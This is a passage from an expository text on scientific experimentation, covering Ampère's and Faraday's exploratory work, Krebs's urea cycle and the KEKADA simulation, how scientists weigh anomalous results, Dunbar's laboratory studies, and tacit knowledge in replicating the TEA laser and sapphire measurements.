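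Slow feedback also changes which search is best. Sackman, Erikson and Grant, in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, found that programmers debugged faster with direct access to a computer than without it, although individual programmers differed greatly. If the biologist needs three weeks to build and test a strain, halving will take her 30 weeks. If she can work on many strains at once, she could first test 31 evenly spaced ones, which would narrow the cause to 32 differences, and then test 31 more within that group. She would run 62 tests instead of 10, but finish in six weeks.

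Vessey's novices lacked the habit of checking a new hypothesis against results they already had. This habit is more useful to the biologist than to the programmer, because the check takes her a few minutes and could save her a three-week test.

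## Exploring before there is a theory: the notebooks of great experimenters

In July 1820, the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted announced that a compass needle turned when he held a wire carrying an electric current near it. The needle swung one way if the wire was above it and the other way if the wire was below. Scientists across Europe reproduced the effect easily but struggled to describe it, because they were used to describing forces as attractions and repulsions, and neither word seemed to fit.

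Steinle (2016), in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation*, notes that a report of one trial could take half a page, although the apparatus was only a battery, a wire and a needle. Authors had to give the positions of the battery and the experimenter by compass direction, and the description applied only to that trial.

Friedrich Steinle, a historian of science, calls the work that such a situation demands *exploratory experimentation*, the systematic variation of conditions to find regularities before a theory is available to test. Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, sets out its guidelines, which amount to five steps:

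1. Vary many conditions, such as the position of the wire, the direction of the current and the strength of the battery.
2. Find out which conditions the effect needs and which only modify it.
3. Look for rules that hold every time.
4. Find or invent concepts that can express those rules.
5. Build an arrangement with only the necessary conditions, so that the rule is easy to see.

The BigTrak students who varied their programs without a hypothesis did something similar, but they already had words for everything the tank did. An explorer also has no list of hypotheses, so he or she can't calculate expected information gain.

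A rule can be useful before anyone can explain it. Ross (1965), in *The search for electromagnetic induction, 1820–1831*, describes how J. S. C. Schweigger, in Halle, used one within two months of Ørsted's announcement. The rule was that a current flowing above a compass needle turns it one way, and the same current flowing below turns it the other way. If the wire loops around the needle, the current also changes direction between top and bottom, so both parts turn the needle the same way and the effect doubles. Adding more turns of wire makes a sensitive detector of weak currents.

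### Ampère's three weeks

News of Ørsted's discovery reached the Academy of Sciences in Paris in early September 1820. André-Marie Ampère, a 45-year-old mathematics professor who had done no systematic research in physics, presented his first results there on 18 September and more on 25 September. He left no numbered laboratory diary. Steinle reconstructed the work from manuscripts that Ampère wrote while he was doing it, many of them previously unknown. The manuscripts show the order of his ideas, but not how many trials he ran.

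The Earth's magnetism pulled the needle north while the current turned it another way. Ampère therefore mounted a needle so that the Earth could not turn it, and found that it settled at right angles to the wire. He then needed a way to state which end pointed where. In the *Memoir Presented to the Royal Academy of Sciences, October 2, 1820*, he replaced the half-page descriptions with one rule, which uses an imaginary person lying along the wire and facing the needle, with the current flowing from feet to head. The needle's north pole always swings to that person's left.

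Ampère also found that the battery itself turned a needle, as if the current flowed through it and around the whole circuit. He came to suspect that magnets contain circulating currents. If they do, two wires carrying current should act on each other with no magnet present. His first attempt to show this, at home with the physicist Augustin Fresnel, failed. Ampère blamed weak batteries instead of abandoning the idea, which was his most important. He bought a larger battery and succeeded on 25 September, when two coils attracted or repelled each other depending on the directions of their currents.

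He described all this to his son the same day, in a letter that Blondel quotes in *Ampère, le « Newton de l'électricité »*. He wrote that he had thought constantly about Ørsted's discovery and had done nothing but write a great theory and try the experiments it suggested, all of which had succeeded. Yet in the same letter he mentions the failure with the weak batteries. Steinle's reconstruction also contradicts the claim that theory came first, since Ampère had no clearly defined research programme until the end of those three weeks. Earlier historians missed the exploratory phase, partly because of how Ampère later described his work.

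The letter may still be partly right, because an idea about magnets led Ampère to try two coils, even if he had reached that idea by exploring. Feest and Devezer (2025) argue that exploratory and theoretical work need not exclude each other, and Ampère seems to have moved from one to the other within days.

### Four experiments for one law

Between October 1820 and January 1821, Ampère tried to measure the forces precisely and failed. He later relied on experiments in which the forces cancel, so that he only had to see whether a movable part stayed still. He used four of these to support his law for the force between two tiny pieces of current, which Hofmann (2026), in *The providential timing of scientific discovery*, gives in this form:

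force = (*i* *i*′ *ds* *ds*′ / *r*²) × (sin α sin β cos γ − ½ cos α cos β)

Here *i* and *i*′ are the strengths of the currents, *ds* and *ds*′ are the lengths of the two pieces, and *r* is the distance between them. The angles describe the directions of the pieces. When the two pieces are side by side and their currents run in the same direction, the second bracket equals 1 and the pieces attract. If one current is reversed, the bracket equals −1 and the pieces repel.

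Experiment had to supply two numbers in the law, the power of the distance (2) and the fraction (½). The third demonstration fixed the relationship between them, so Ampère needed only one more demonstration to determine both. He could design such informative experiments only because he already had concepts such as a current's direction and its action on another current. In the title of his 1826 treatise, Ampère claimed to have deduced the theory solely from experience, but at the end he admitted that he had not had time to build two of the instruments it depicted. One was for the fourth demonstration, which was supposed to establish the power of the distance.

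### Faraday's circles

Michael Faraday, a laboratory assistant at the Royal Institution in London, took up electromagnetism in the summer of 1821, writing a survey of the field and repeating other people's experiments for it. *Michael Faraday's "Historical Sketch of Electro-Magnetism" and the Theory-Dependence of Experimentation* draws attention to the methods he described in the survey for separating a result from the theory that had led someone to look for it.

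On 3 September 1821, Faraday recorded how a magnetic pole behaved at different positions around an upright wire. In some positions the pole and wire seemed to attract each other, and in others to repel. He realized that both effects were parts of a single motion, in which the pole and the wire each tried to circle the other, so a wire free to move should continuously circle a fixed pole. To test this, he stood a magnet in mercury and let the lower end of a wire move in the liquid around it. When he passed a current through the wire, it circled the magnet. He wrote, "Very satisfactory, but make more sensible apparatus," meaning apparatus that would make the effect more obvious, and he built it the next day.

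Faraday's diary makes finding the circles look easier than it was. *Precipitate Replications* (Tweney, Mears and colleagues, 2002) describes how the historian David Gooding repeated the experiments and concluded that Faraday had to find the circles by coordinating eye, hand and brain. When Gooding hung a needle on a thread near the wire, it jumped back and forth chaotically. An entry summarizing what happens all round the wire may therefore cover a great many trials, so counting entries would make Faraday look much more efficient than he was.

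Faraday continued exploring until December. He treated rotation as the simple case and explained attraction and repulsion as its products. Ampère instead took attraction and repulsion between currents as basic and derived rotation from them. According to Steinle, the two sets of concepts were incompatible, and physicists argued over later versions of them for much of the century. An experimenter's efficiency is hard to define when there is no agreed answer to reach. Both men described the effects successfully, and neither could have refuted the other by pointing to a result.

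### Ten days in 1831

Faraday's discovery of electromagnetic induction, the production of a current by a changing magnetic field, also took either one day or almost six years, depending on whether the count starts with the successful experiment or with the question behind it. The Copper Development Association's *Faraday's Famous Ten Days* describes the success of 29 August 1831. Faraday had wound coils of copper wire on opposite sides of an iron ring six inches across. When he connected a coil on one side to a battery, a current appeared briefly in a coil on the other side. He had wondered since 1825 whether one current could produce another, and his attempt that year had failed.

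Faraday's "ten days" of laboratory work were spread over about ten weeks. At least five diary entries record failed attempts to produce a spark from the induced current, the first on the day of the discovery. In an earlier analysis of the diary, Ryan Tweney and a colleague found that Faraday at first pursued results that supported his expectations and ignored those that might have counted against them. Later he explicitly tried to prove himself wrong. This fits Tweney's view that confirmation should come before disconfirmation, but we can't tell from a single successful case whether the order helped.

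Faraday published his results in a different order. In his 1832 paper, *Experimental Researches in Electricity*, he first described currents induced between coils wound on wood, and put the iron ring in the next section. This order explains induction more clearly because it introduces the simplest arrangement first. But a reader who took the paper as a history would think he had begun with the weakest effect and strengthened it with iron. He did include a failure, in which the coils on wood produced nothing he could detect with ten pairs of battery plates. With 100 pairs, they produced a slight effect.

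### Repeating the gold experiments

Faraday spent most of 1856 studying why thin gold films look gold in reflected light but green, blue or purple when light shines through them. He wrote 1,160 numbered diary entries, filling about 300 pages, and more than 600 of his slides and other specimens survive. He began his own laboratory work on 5 February by making gold precipitates, solid grains that settle out of a liquid. Chemists had long known how to do this, and he did not explain in the diary why he did it. Some historians took the apparent aimlessness as a sign that the ageing Faraday's powers were declining.

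Tweney and colleagues repeated the work and expected the precipitates to be a warm-up. The first difficulty was that Faraday had written only that he prepared a "standard weak solution of Gold". They tried two commercial gold salts, but both left deposits, so the strength of the solutions was uncertain. They eventually dissolved 217 milligrams of pure gold wire in acid. They also made a *colloid*, a liquid containing particles too small to see or to settle, and compared the three preparations.

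| Preparation | In room light | With a beam of light passing through |
|---|---|---|
| Solution of gold salt | Clear yellow | No visible path |
| Colloid | Clear red | Bright path |
| Precipitate, after shaking | Cloudy, with visible grains | Broadly scattered light |

In room light, the colloid looks like a solution, but under a beam of light it looks more like the precipitate. On 6 February, Faraday worked out an optical method for examining precipitates. That evening, at a friend's house, he noticed a "very fine red fluid" left over from washing a gold film. He returned to it on 18 February and asked whether its gold was in the same state as the gold in the films. His work with precipitates had given him a way to recognize that the fluid contained metal particles.

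The repetition is good evidence that the early experiments were useful. It is weaker evidence of what Faraday was thinking, because the diary does not record him comparing the three preparations side by side, and Tweney and colleagues had to infer the sequence of his ideas. They also made their colloid by a modern method.

It is hard to judge how successful Faraday's year of work was. He never fully explained how the films change the colour of light, which was his original question, but he discovered that metals can form colloids and that colloids scatter light.

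### A program that pursues surprises

The biochemist Hans Krebs started from a clearer question than Ampère or Faraday did. In 1931, he and Kurt Henseleit, a medical student, wanted to find out how the liver turns ammonia into urea, the waste product that carries nitrogen out of the body. They put slices of liver in a solution, added various substances, and measured how much urea formed. In November, they found that adding ammonia together with ornithine, an amino acid, produced far more urea than they expected.

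They spent the following months investigating this effect. Related substances did not produce it, and a little ornithine led to more urea than its own nitrogen could have supplied, so the liver had to be reusing ornithine rather than consuming it. In 1932, Krebs proposed a cycle in which ornithine takes up ammonia and carbon dioxide, passes through two intermediate compounds, then releases urea and becomes ornithine again.

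The historian Frederic Holmes reconstructed this work in detail from Krebs's notebooks and interviews with him. In *The processes of scientific discovery*, Kulkarni and Simon used the reconstruction to build KEKADA, a program with several kinds of *heuristic*, or rule of thumb.

| Kind of heuristic | What it does | Example from the urea work |
|---|---|---|
| Problem chooser | Selects a problem to work on | How does the liver make urea? |
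| Hypothesis generator | Proposes explanations | An amino acid supplies some of the nitrogen |
| Experiment proposer | Suggests a test | Add an amino acid and ammonia to liver slices |
| Expectation setter | Predicts a range of results | About as much urea as from ammonia alone |
| Problem generator | Adds new problems to the list | Why does ornithine have such a large effect? |
| Hypothesis and confidence modifiers | Revise explanations and how strongly the program believes them | Ornithine acts as a catalyst |

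The surprise heuristic connects the fourth and fifth rows. If a result falls outside the expected range, explaining it becomes a new problem for KEKADA. The program can then test related substances to see how far the effect extends, or vary the conditions to see which ones matter. It has no laboratory, so people supply the results.

A surprise also requires an expectation. KEKADA would miss the ornithine result if its expected range were too wide, and would pursue every measurement error if the range were too narrow. Krebs's knowledge of what liver slices normally do was therefore as important as his willingness to change direction.

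The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science describes work on the urea cycle as the first detailed simulation of experimental discovery, and notes that Holmes, Herbert Simon and Gerd Graßhoff investigated the case independently. Kulkarni and Simon argued that many of the heuristics in their program, KEKADA, were general enough to model experimentation beyond Krebs's work. But they built the program around a surprise that turned out to be important, so its success can't show how often following a surprise leads nowhere.

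### Were they better experimenters?

These scientists ran many experiments when each trial took little time or effort, and Faraday's year on gold is the clearest example. Moving a needle around a wire takes seconds, so there was little reason to think longer about each trial just to run fewer. Ampère's four demonstrations came only after he knew what he wanted to establish. The records therefore don't support the idea that great experimenters always need few experiments, though others might have needed more.

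It is also risky to infer the causes of success by studying only successful people. Suppose 90 of 100 biochemists pursue surprising results and the other ten ignore them, and one in ten of each group makes a major discovery. Nine of the ten discoverers will have pursued surprises, even though doing so made no difference. To find this out, a historian would also need the notebooks of the 90 biochemists who made no major discovery.

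Scientists across Europe investigated Ørsted's effect at the same time, so this episode comes closer than most to providing a comparison group. Steinle finds that they reacted in strikingly similar ways and that much of their work aimed at finding adequate concepts. If many people explored in similar ways, exploring can't by itself explain why Ampère and Faraday went further. But Steinle only sketches the wider response and does not claim to have measured anyone's efficiency. He claims that exploration can be systematic and can produce new concepts, and the two case studies support this well.

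Faraday had unlimited access to one of the best laboratories of his time and a year of published results to build on, while Ampère worked in haste with poor access to equipment. Hofmann accepts that exploratory experiments helped Ampère work so quickly, but also credits his philosophical ideas, his position outside the dominant school of French physics, and good timing. Hofmann thinks Ampère could not have taken advantage of the same discovery in 1814. He was then dealing with the aftermath of a disastrous marriage and a painful love affair, and he wrote three mathematics papers in four months to win election to the Institut, France's national learned body.

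Elizabeth Cavicchi made a small, direct comparison between Faraday and a beginner. She repeated some of his magnetic experiments of 1845 and studied a student exploring bar magnets and iron needles. She found that the student's confusions resembled Faraday's, and that Faraday made progress by exposing ambiguities he had not noticed before, rather than by steadily refining an explanation. Initial confusion was evidently not a sign of a poor experimenter. But the comparison covers only Faraday and one student, who worked on different problems more than a century apart, so it doesn't show what Faraday did better.

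## Deciding what to do with an unexpected result

Krebs was right to pursue the ornithine effect, but he couldn't be sure of that when he first saw it. A contaminated bottle could also have given him an unusually high reading, in which case he might have spent months trying to explain an experimental error.

An *anomaly* is a result that conflicts with what the investigator's theory predicts. An investigator who gets one can ignore it, blame the method, repeat the experiment, adjust her theory or replace it. Most of these choices can waste experiments. If she changes her theory because of a faulty measurement, her next experiments will test a worse theory. If she blames the method for a real effect, she will keep trying to fix an experiment that already works.

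### Seven responses

The psychologists Clark Chinn and William Brewer surveyed psychological and historical studies and listed seven ways people respond to anomalous data. *How Scientists Reason* (Baker, 1994) summarizes the list. Suppose the baker believes that old yeast makes her loaves flat, but a loaf made with old yeast rises well.

| Response | What the baker does |
|---|---|
| Ignore the result | Carries on baking and never mentions the loaf |
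| Reject it | Decides that she must have opened a fresh packet by mistake |
| Exclude it | Points out that it was a rye loaf and says her theory is only about wheat bread |
| Hold it in abeyance | Admits that she can't explain the loaf, but expects that her theory eventually will |
| Reinterpret it | Accepts that the loaf rose, but gives the credit to steam instead of yeast |
| Make a peripheral change to the theory | Decides that old yeast does work if the dough has longer to rise |
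| Change the theory | Concludes that her cold kitchen, not the yeast, was making the loaves flat |

The list classifies how people interpret a result, not what they do next, so it leaves out repeating the experiment. A baker who can't choose between these responses can bake another loaf the same way.

In 1991, Brewer and Chinn also gave undergraduates texts on special relativity and quantum mechanics that contradicted the students' deeply held beliefs. The students understood the new theories but did not believe them. In a study they published in 1992, some students read a large amount of evidence that a meteor impact had killed the dinosaurs. When all the students then read evidence against this theory, those who had seen more support for it were less likely to abandon it.

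The dinosaur result may not reflect bias. Students who had read more evidence for the theory had better reason to keep it, and they couldn't run an experiment to check whether the new evidence was sound.

### When to doubt the method

Suppose an investigator gives her theory a probability of 0.9, and her method gives the wrong answer one time in five. She will then see a surprising result with probability 0.2 if the theory is true and 0.8 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the theory after one surprise is

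(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

The method has therefore probably failed, and she is right to suspect it first. But suppose a second, independent method with the same error rate gives the same surprise. The probability falls to

(0.9 × 0.2²) / (0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.8²) = 0.036 / 0.100 = 0.36.

| Independent surprises | Probability of the theory |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
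| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.01 |

An investigator who judges each surprise separately can badly misjudge her theory. If she starts each time with a 90% probability that the theory is true, she will decide after each of five surprises that the method has probably failed. But together, the five results reduce the theory's probability to about 1%.

This calculation assumes that the repeats are independent. If she has set an incubator to the wrong temperature, she will get the same wrong result however often she repeats the experiment. If every fault always recurred, identical repeats would give her no new information and the probability would stay at 0.69. Exact repeats are good for detecting a one-off mistake, but she needs a different method to detect a lasting fault.

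### Surprises in three laboratories

Dunbar spent a year in four molecular biology laboratories and produced figures on what scientists do there. He used the first four months to get to know the laboratories, and by the end of the year he had followed 19 research projects. People trained in molecular biology transcribed the recordings of the weekly meetings. Coders then classified the results and the reasoning about them, statement by statement.

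In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004), Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, including Dunbar, analysed 12 meetings, four from each of three laboratories. The scientists discussed 165 experiments in these meetings.

| What happened | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results reported | 417 | |
| Results that conflicted with the prediction | 223 | 53% of all results |
| Conflicting results first blamed on the method | 196 | 88% of conflicting results |
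| Conflicting results first explained by theory | 27 | 12% of conflicting results |
| Conflicting results followed up | 154 | 69% of conflicting results |
| Conflicting results that recurred | 84 | 55% of those followed up |
| Recurring results then explained by theory | 51 | 61% of those that recurred |
| Recurring results still blamed on the method | 33 | 39% of those that recurred |

These scientists headed or worked in leading laboratories, yet more than half of their results conflicted with their predictions. They usually suspected the method first, and in interviews after the meetings they said they knew how often methods fail. When a conflicting result recurred, they became about five times as likely to offer a theoretical explanation. This is roughly what they should do according to the calculation.

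The scientists may still have been a little too quick to blame the method. Of the 154 results they followed up, 70 did not recur and 33 recurred but still seemed to be caused by the method. Even if all 103 were errors, that is 67%, compared with the 88% that the scientists first blamed on the method. The comparison is rough, because they did not follow up 69 of the conflicting results, and nobody independently checked their explanations. Many of the experiments also tested new methods, and it is natural to suspect the method when one of those fails.

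The figures don't measure how often scientists ignore anomalies. A researcher who discarded a strange result might never mention it at a meeting, so the coders would not have counted it.

### What a control adds

Scientists can reduce their doubts about the method by including *controls*, extra conditions whose results they can predict. *Constraints on the experimental design process in real-world science* (Baker and Dunbar, 1996) describes a meeting at a Canadian immunology laboratory where a graduate student, called Ellen in the paper, discussed a technique she had not yet got to work. She wanted to find which cells in a tissue contained a particular enzyme by adding a probe that should stick to those cells. Each attempt took about six weeks.

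Ellen planned to begin with the tissue alone. The head of the laboratory insisted that she also include cells known to give a signal and untreated cells of the same kind, which should give none. Without a *positive control*, a condition that should show the effect if the technique works, she could not tell whether a blank result meant that the tissue lacked the enzyme or that the probe had failed again.

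The earlier calculation can be extended to show what this is worth. Suppose the investigator discards every run in which the controls fail, and that the remaining runs give the wrong answer only one time in 20. A single surprise then lowers her theory from 0.9 to

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

That is slightly lower than the 0.36 she reached after two surprises without controls. For someone in Ellen's position, a few extra samples could replace a second six-week experiment. An investigator who leaves out the controls runs fewer conditions but may need more experiments.

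### Choosing which surprises to pursue

KEKADA, the program that modelled Krebs's work, treats each surprise as a new problem to explain. A laboratory that did this would struggle to finish its projects. Baker studied four meetings of the largest of Dunbar's laboratories, which worked on immunology. The presenters reported on 70 experimental conditions. Of these, 22 gave the expected result, 27 gave an unexpected one, and 21 were exploratory or had no prediction that she could identify.

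The scientists paid much more attention to the unexpected results than to the expected ones. Presenters reasoned about the unexpected results in 164 passages, compared with 43 for the expected results. Their colleagues made 176 comments or queries about the unexpected results and 23 about the expected ones. But most of the attention to unexpected results went to between four and ten of them, and only 14 of the 27 unexpected results led anyone to propose a new hypothesis.

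Some unexpected results agreed with the scientist's hypothesis, as when a molecule protected mice from radiation far better than the researcher had predicted. Others conflicted with the hypothesis. Six of these conflicting results came from conditions that tested the hypothesis directly, not from controls, and all six led to new hypotheses. Only eight of the other 21 unexpected results did. Baker points out that ignoring an unexpected result in a control is risky, because the result may mean that the whole experiment has failed.

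Scientists also need to know enough to make sense of a surprise. Some unexpected results drew no comment at the meetings, and nothing came of them. Others had obvious implications, such as contradicting an old assumption in the field, and prompted a lot of theorizing. Cost and purpose also affected which results scientists pursued. One researcher did not pursue a result with broad theoretical implications because his goal was to cure a disease.

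Dunbar adds that early in a project, scientists ignored a surprise if it conflicted only with a minor assumption they had made to get the experiment to work, but paid attention if it conflicted with a central belief of their field. Late in a project, they paid attention to both kinds. This makes sense if early experiments fail more often, because a result is more informative once the scientist trusts her procedure.

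Baker's study counted different things from that of Fugelsang and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem contradictory. Baker counted passages of reasoning about unexpected results, and only 18 of 255 tried to explain the results away, for instance by saying that someone had done the experiment incorrectly. Fugelsang and colleagues counted conflicting results, and the scientists first blamed the method for 88% of them. A count of passages gives theory more weight, because a scientist can blame the temperature in one sentence, while a group may discuss a new theory for half an hour. The laboratories probably differed too. Baker's had 22 postdoctoral researchers, while each of those in the other study had three or four.

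The coding also involved judgment. Dunbar classifies the same 70 conditions as 22 expected, 18 unexpected and 30 exploratory. Baker had found no clear prior hypothesis for nine of her 27 unexpected results, so Dunbar probably moved those nine into the exploratory group. Moving them lowers the share of unexpected results from 39% to 26%.

Dunbar and Baker also chose this laboratory because it had many expected and unexpected results to analyse, and Baker chose one of the two presenters because he made an important discovery at one of the meetings. Her study is therefore much stronger evidence that good scientists can take surprises seriously than it is of how often scientists in general do so.

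Dunbar's group later extended the observations to eight laboratories at two universities, half in molecular biology and half in immunology. *"On-Line" Inductive Reasoning in Scientific Laboratories* (Dunbar, 1997) reports that scientists usually first tried to classify a result under a concept they already had. If that failed, they looked for a chain of causes linking it to something familiar, often by analogy, and only then proposed a new concept. This adds evidence but is not an independent replication, because the same group collected and analysed the recordings. In a stronger test, another team would observe ordinary laboratories as well as famous ones, and count the surprises and the responses to them in the same way.

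### Analogies and awkward questions

Scientists used analogies to repair experiments as well as to explain results. Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, four meetings from each of the laboratories he originally studied. Scientists used 45 to explain something (usually a point about methods), 23 to form a hypothesis, 21 to design an experiment and 10 to fix one that had gone wrong. To fix an experiment, they often looked for a similar one that had worked and borrowed a step from it.

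Only two of the 99 analogies came from outside biology. In one, a scientist used a monkey typing Shakespeare to describe a result that might be due to chance. Forty compared two things within the same organism, and 57 drew on a different organism. For example, a scientist who doesn't know what a gene does in the malaria parasite can search a database for a similar gene in another species, then suppose that both do the same job. The search may also lead her to methods others used to study the second gene.

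Domain experts can draw on past work in their field when a result is unexpected, an advantage that people solving an invented puzzle lack. In 22 of the 40 comparisons within one organism, the scientist recalled an earlier experiment from the same laboratory. A newcomer with equally good general skills could not have recalled those experiments.

Colleagues can also stop a scientist from reading too much into a result. At one meeting, a postdoctoral researcher studying HIV drew 11 general conclusions from five sets of findings. Other lab members narrowed, broadened, replaced or rejected seven of them. The blog xcorr quotes a 1995 chapter in which Dunbar argues that scientists are most likely to change their ideas substantially when a result surprises them, they believe it is not an error, and colleagues challenge their interpretation.

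In the same chapter, Dunbar recommends that laboratories recruit people with different but overlapping backgrounds. In laboratories where everyone had similar knowledge, scientists tended to respond to problems by changing temperatures, concentrations and other settings until the experiment worked. The recommendation is plausible, but he observed too few laboratories to separate the effect of mixed backgrounds from the effects of other differences between the laboratories.

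### Students in simulated laboratories

Dunbar also created a simulated laboratory where students could face a surprise under controlled conditions. He gave them some facts about genetics and tools like those of a real laboratory, and asked them to discover how certain genes control others. The problem resembled one that Jacques Monod and François Jacob had solved when they found that some genes keep others switched off until the cell needs them.

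According to Global Cognition, a website about thinking skills, some of the students kept looking for evidence to support their first hypothesis after their results conflicted with it, and none of them found the real mechanism. Others made explaining the unexpected results their new goal, and they usually succeeded.

This comparison has the same weakness as the one between Theorists and Experimenters in the BigTrak study, because the students chose their own approach. Those who changed their goal may have understood genetics better. A second experiment, which Baker describes, is more convincing. Dunbar changed the task so that students could reach their original goal before they saw the conflicting results. Most of them then paid attention to those results and used them, whereas most students in the first version had ignored them. An unfinished goal can apparently keep people from pursuing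 a surprise they would otherwise investigate.

Fugelsang and colleagues tested whether repeated evidence would change students' minds as it had changed the biologists'. They gave 32 people imaginary data on whether a red pill made patients happy. Some descriptions of the pill gave a good reason to expect an effect, such as that it raised the level of a chemical linked to mood. Others gave a reason to expect none, such as that it only slowed the growth of a bacterium. Participants saw data on 40 patients, one at a time, and after every ten they rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the pill caused happiness.

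In the strong data, the chance of happiness was 70 percentage points higher with the red pill than with a blue one, and in the weak data it was 30 points higher. Ratings differed by 2.03 points between the strong and weak data when an effect was plausible, but by only 1.27 points when it was implausible. Participants with an implausible explanation gave more weight to the data as the number of patients grew. After 40 patients, the data no longer influenced ratings significantly less when an effect was implausible, although participants still rated plausible explanations higher.

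Fugelsang and colleagues conclude that scientists and students respond to surprises in similar ways. Both groups became more willing to accept an unexpected result as evidence accumulated. But the students only watched data arrive and gave ratings, while the biologists had to decide whether to spend weeks on another experiment. No scientists did the pill task, so the study can't show whether research training improves this kind of judgment.

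Warning people about errors can also make them too ready to dismiss evidence. In a 1986 study that Baker describes, Gorman told people working on a rule-discovery puzzle that some of the answers they received might be wrong, although all were right. Those trying to disprove their ideas then found the rule less often, partly because they dismissed answers that contradicted those ideas as errors and partly because they spent time checking.

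Some evidence suggests that people handle surprises better as they gain experience. In the passage that xcorr quotes, Dunbar says that less experienced scientists were more willing than their senior colleagues to keep a hypothesis. Baker also cites a study by Arocha and Patel in which senior medical students were less likely than junior ones to ignore data that conflicted with their hypotheses. The senior students knew more medicine, though, so they may have been better at recognizing a conflict rather than more willing to change their minds.

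## Making apparatus work and knowing that it does

Ellen, the graduate student whose probe kept failing, spent six weeks on each attempt to get a technique to work. Until it did, she couldn't test anything with it. Scientists do a great deal of this work, and published instructions often leave out something they need. Part of what is missing is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people use but cannot fully write down. A baker may feel when dough has been kneaded enough, but a reader of her recipe learns only to "knead until smooth". The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea, and the sociologist Harry Collins looked for it in laboratories.

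### A laser nobody could build from the instructions

Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half an atmosphere, because electricity tends to jump through dense gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

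Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, located seven British laboratories that had built or were building the TEA laser in 1971, and interviewed their members. He later interviewed scientists at the North American laboratories that had passed on the technique. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from an intermediary who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

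Secrecy explains some of this. One scientist said that he always told visitors the truth, but not the whole truth. The evidence therefore mixes knowledge that people couldn't write down with knowledge they preferred to keep to themselves. But the builders often didn't know what mattered either. One had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One British group found such electrodes impossible to make. A second British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both groups' lasers worked.

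Another group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work, and gave up. They may have given up too soon. A scientist told Collins that big lasers work perhaps one day in five, unpredictably. If so, a team that tried a good copy on three days would have about a 51% chance (0.8³) of seeing it fail every time.

Collins admits that the TEA laser probably suits his argument unusually well, because the field was new and physicists had not picked up its skills during their training. He also accepts that someone might be able to build one from written instructions alone. A later article listed part numbers, and researchers at an American laboratory were trying to follow it, though they began by telephoning the authors.

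### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a measurement that physicists outside Russia could not repeat for about 20 years. The *quality factor*, or Q, of a crystal expresses how slowly its vibrations die away. A vibration of frequency *f* shrinks to about 37% of its starting size in a time of

*Q* / (π*f*).

The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so this takes 13 minutes for a Q of 100 million and under three minutes for a Q of 20 million. A team in Moscow had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, but until 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million.

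The crystal hangs in a loop of thread, and energy leaks into the thread as well as dying away inside the crystal. The losses add up:

1/*Q* measured = 1/*Q* of the crystal + 1/*Q* of the suspension.

Suppose the crystal has a Q of 400 million, but the leak through the thread would by itself limit the reading to 50 million. The experimenter then measures 44 million, and she can't tell from the low reading whether the crystal or the suspension is at fault.

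In 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow scientist whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group then tried 20 suspensions in three weeks on a piece of Russian sapphire and reached only about 20 million. When they told Checkhov, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. They still believed him, because they had watched him work. In June 1999, after another week with him, they measured over 100 million.

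Checkhov taught the Glasgow group patience. When several runs in a morning gave the same value, they had been tempted to accept it, but he would go on making tiny adjustments for days. He was also the better experimenter partly because he ran more experiments. The group had been pumping out air for two and a half hours before every measurement. Checkhov halved that time, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for everything except the final reading. He used very short threads, which wasted fewer set-ups, and saved the tungsten wire, which was harder to use, for the end. The group worked 90 hours during his 1999 visit. If a run consisted only of pumping and a 20-minute measurement, they could have fitted about 32 runs into that week by the old method and 57 by his.

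Collins sorts what people pass on through personal contact into five kinds.

| Kind | Why the instructions leave it out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The author keeps it back, or the journal has no room | How good a vacuum the trial runs need |
| Mismatched salience | The author doesn't think to mention it and the reader doesn't think to ask | Using a very short thread |
| Ostensive | People can point to it but can't describe it | How much grease to leave on the thread |
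| Unrecognised | Nobody knows that it matters | The properties of Stradivarius's violin varnish |
| Uncognizable | People do it without knowing how | Forming a grammatical sentence |

Longer and franker papers would fix the problem of concealed knowledge and some of the mismatches, but they would do little to teach readers how to grease the thread. The Russians had published the advice to use a fatty film, such as pork fat, but they could not convey the right amount in words. Checkhov sometimes drew the thread across his nose or behind his ear, but some of the Glasgow physicists had skin too dry for this to work. Collins recommends that papers at least state how many runs a result took at first and how many it takes now, so that readers know how long to persist.

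### The experimenter's regress

The builder of a laser knows when she has succeeded, because a beam comes out. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, had no such test. In 1969, he reported that large aluminium cylinders in his laboratory were vibrating in response to gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that Einstein's theory predicts. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. Collins argues that they were caught in a circle, which he calls the *experimenter's regress*:

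1. To learn whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, physicists need a detector that works.
2. To learn whether a detector works, they check that it gives the correct result.
3. The correct result is a signal if such waves are arriving, and no signal if they are not.
4. To learn which of these is correct, they have to go back to step 1.

A physicist whose detector found nothing could conclude either that there were no gravitational waves to detect or that he had built it badly. Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, says that the dispute ended around 1975 for everyone except Weber and his supporters. He says the results were still ambiguous, but the physicist Richard Garwin rejected Weber's claim outright in print and others then did the same.

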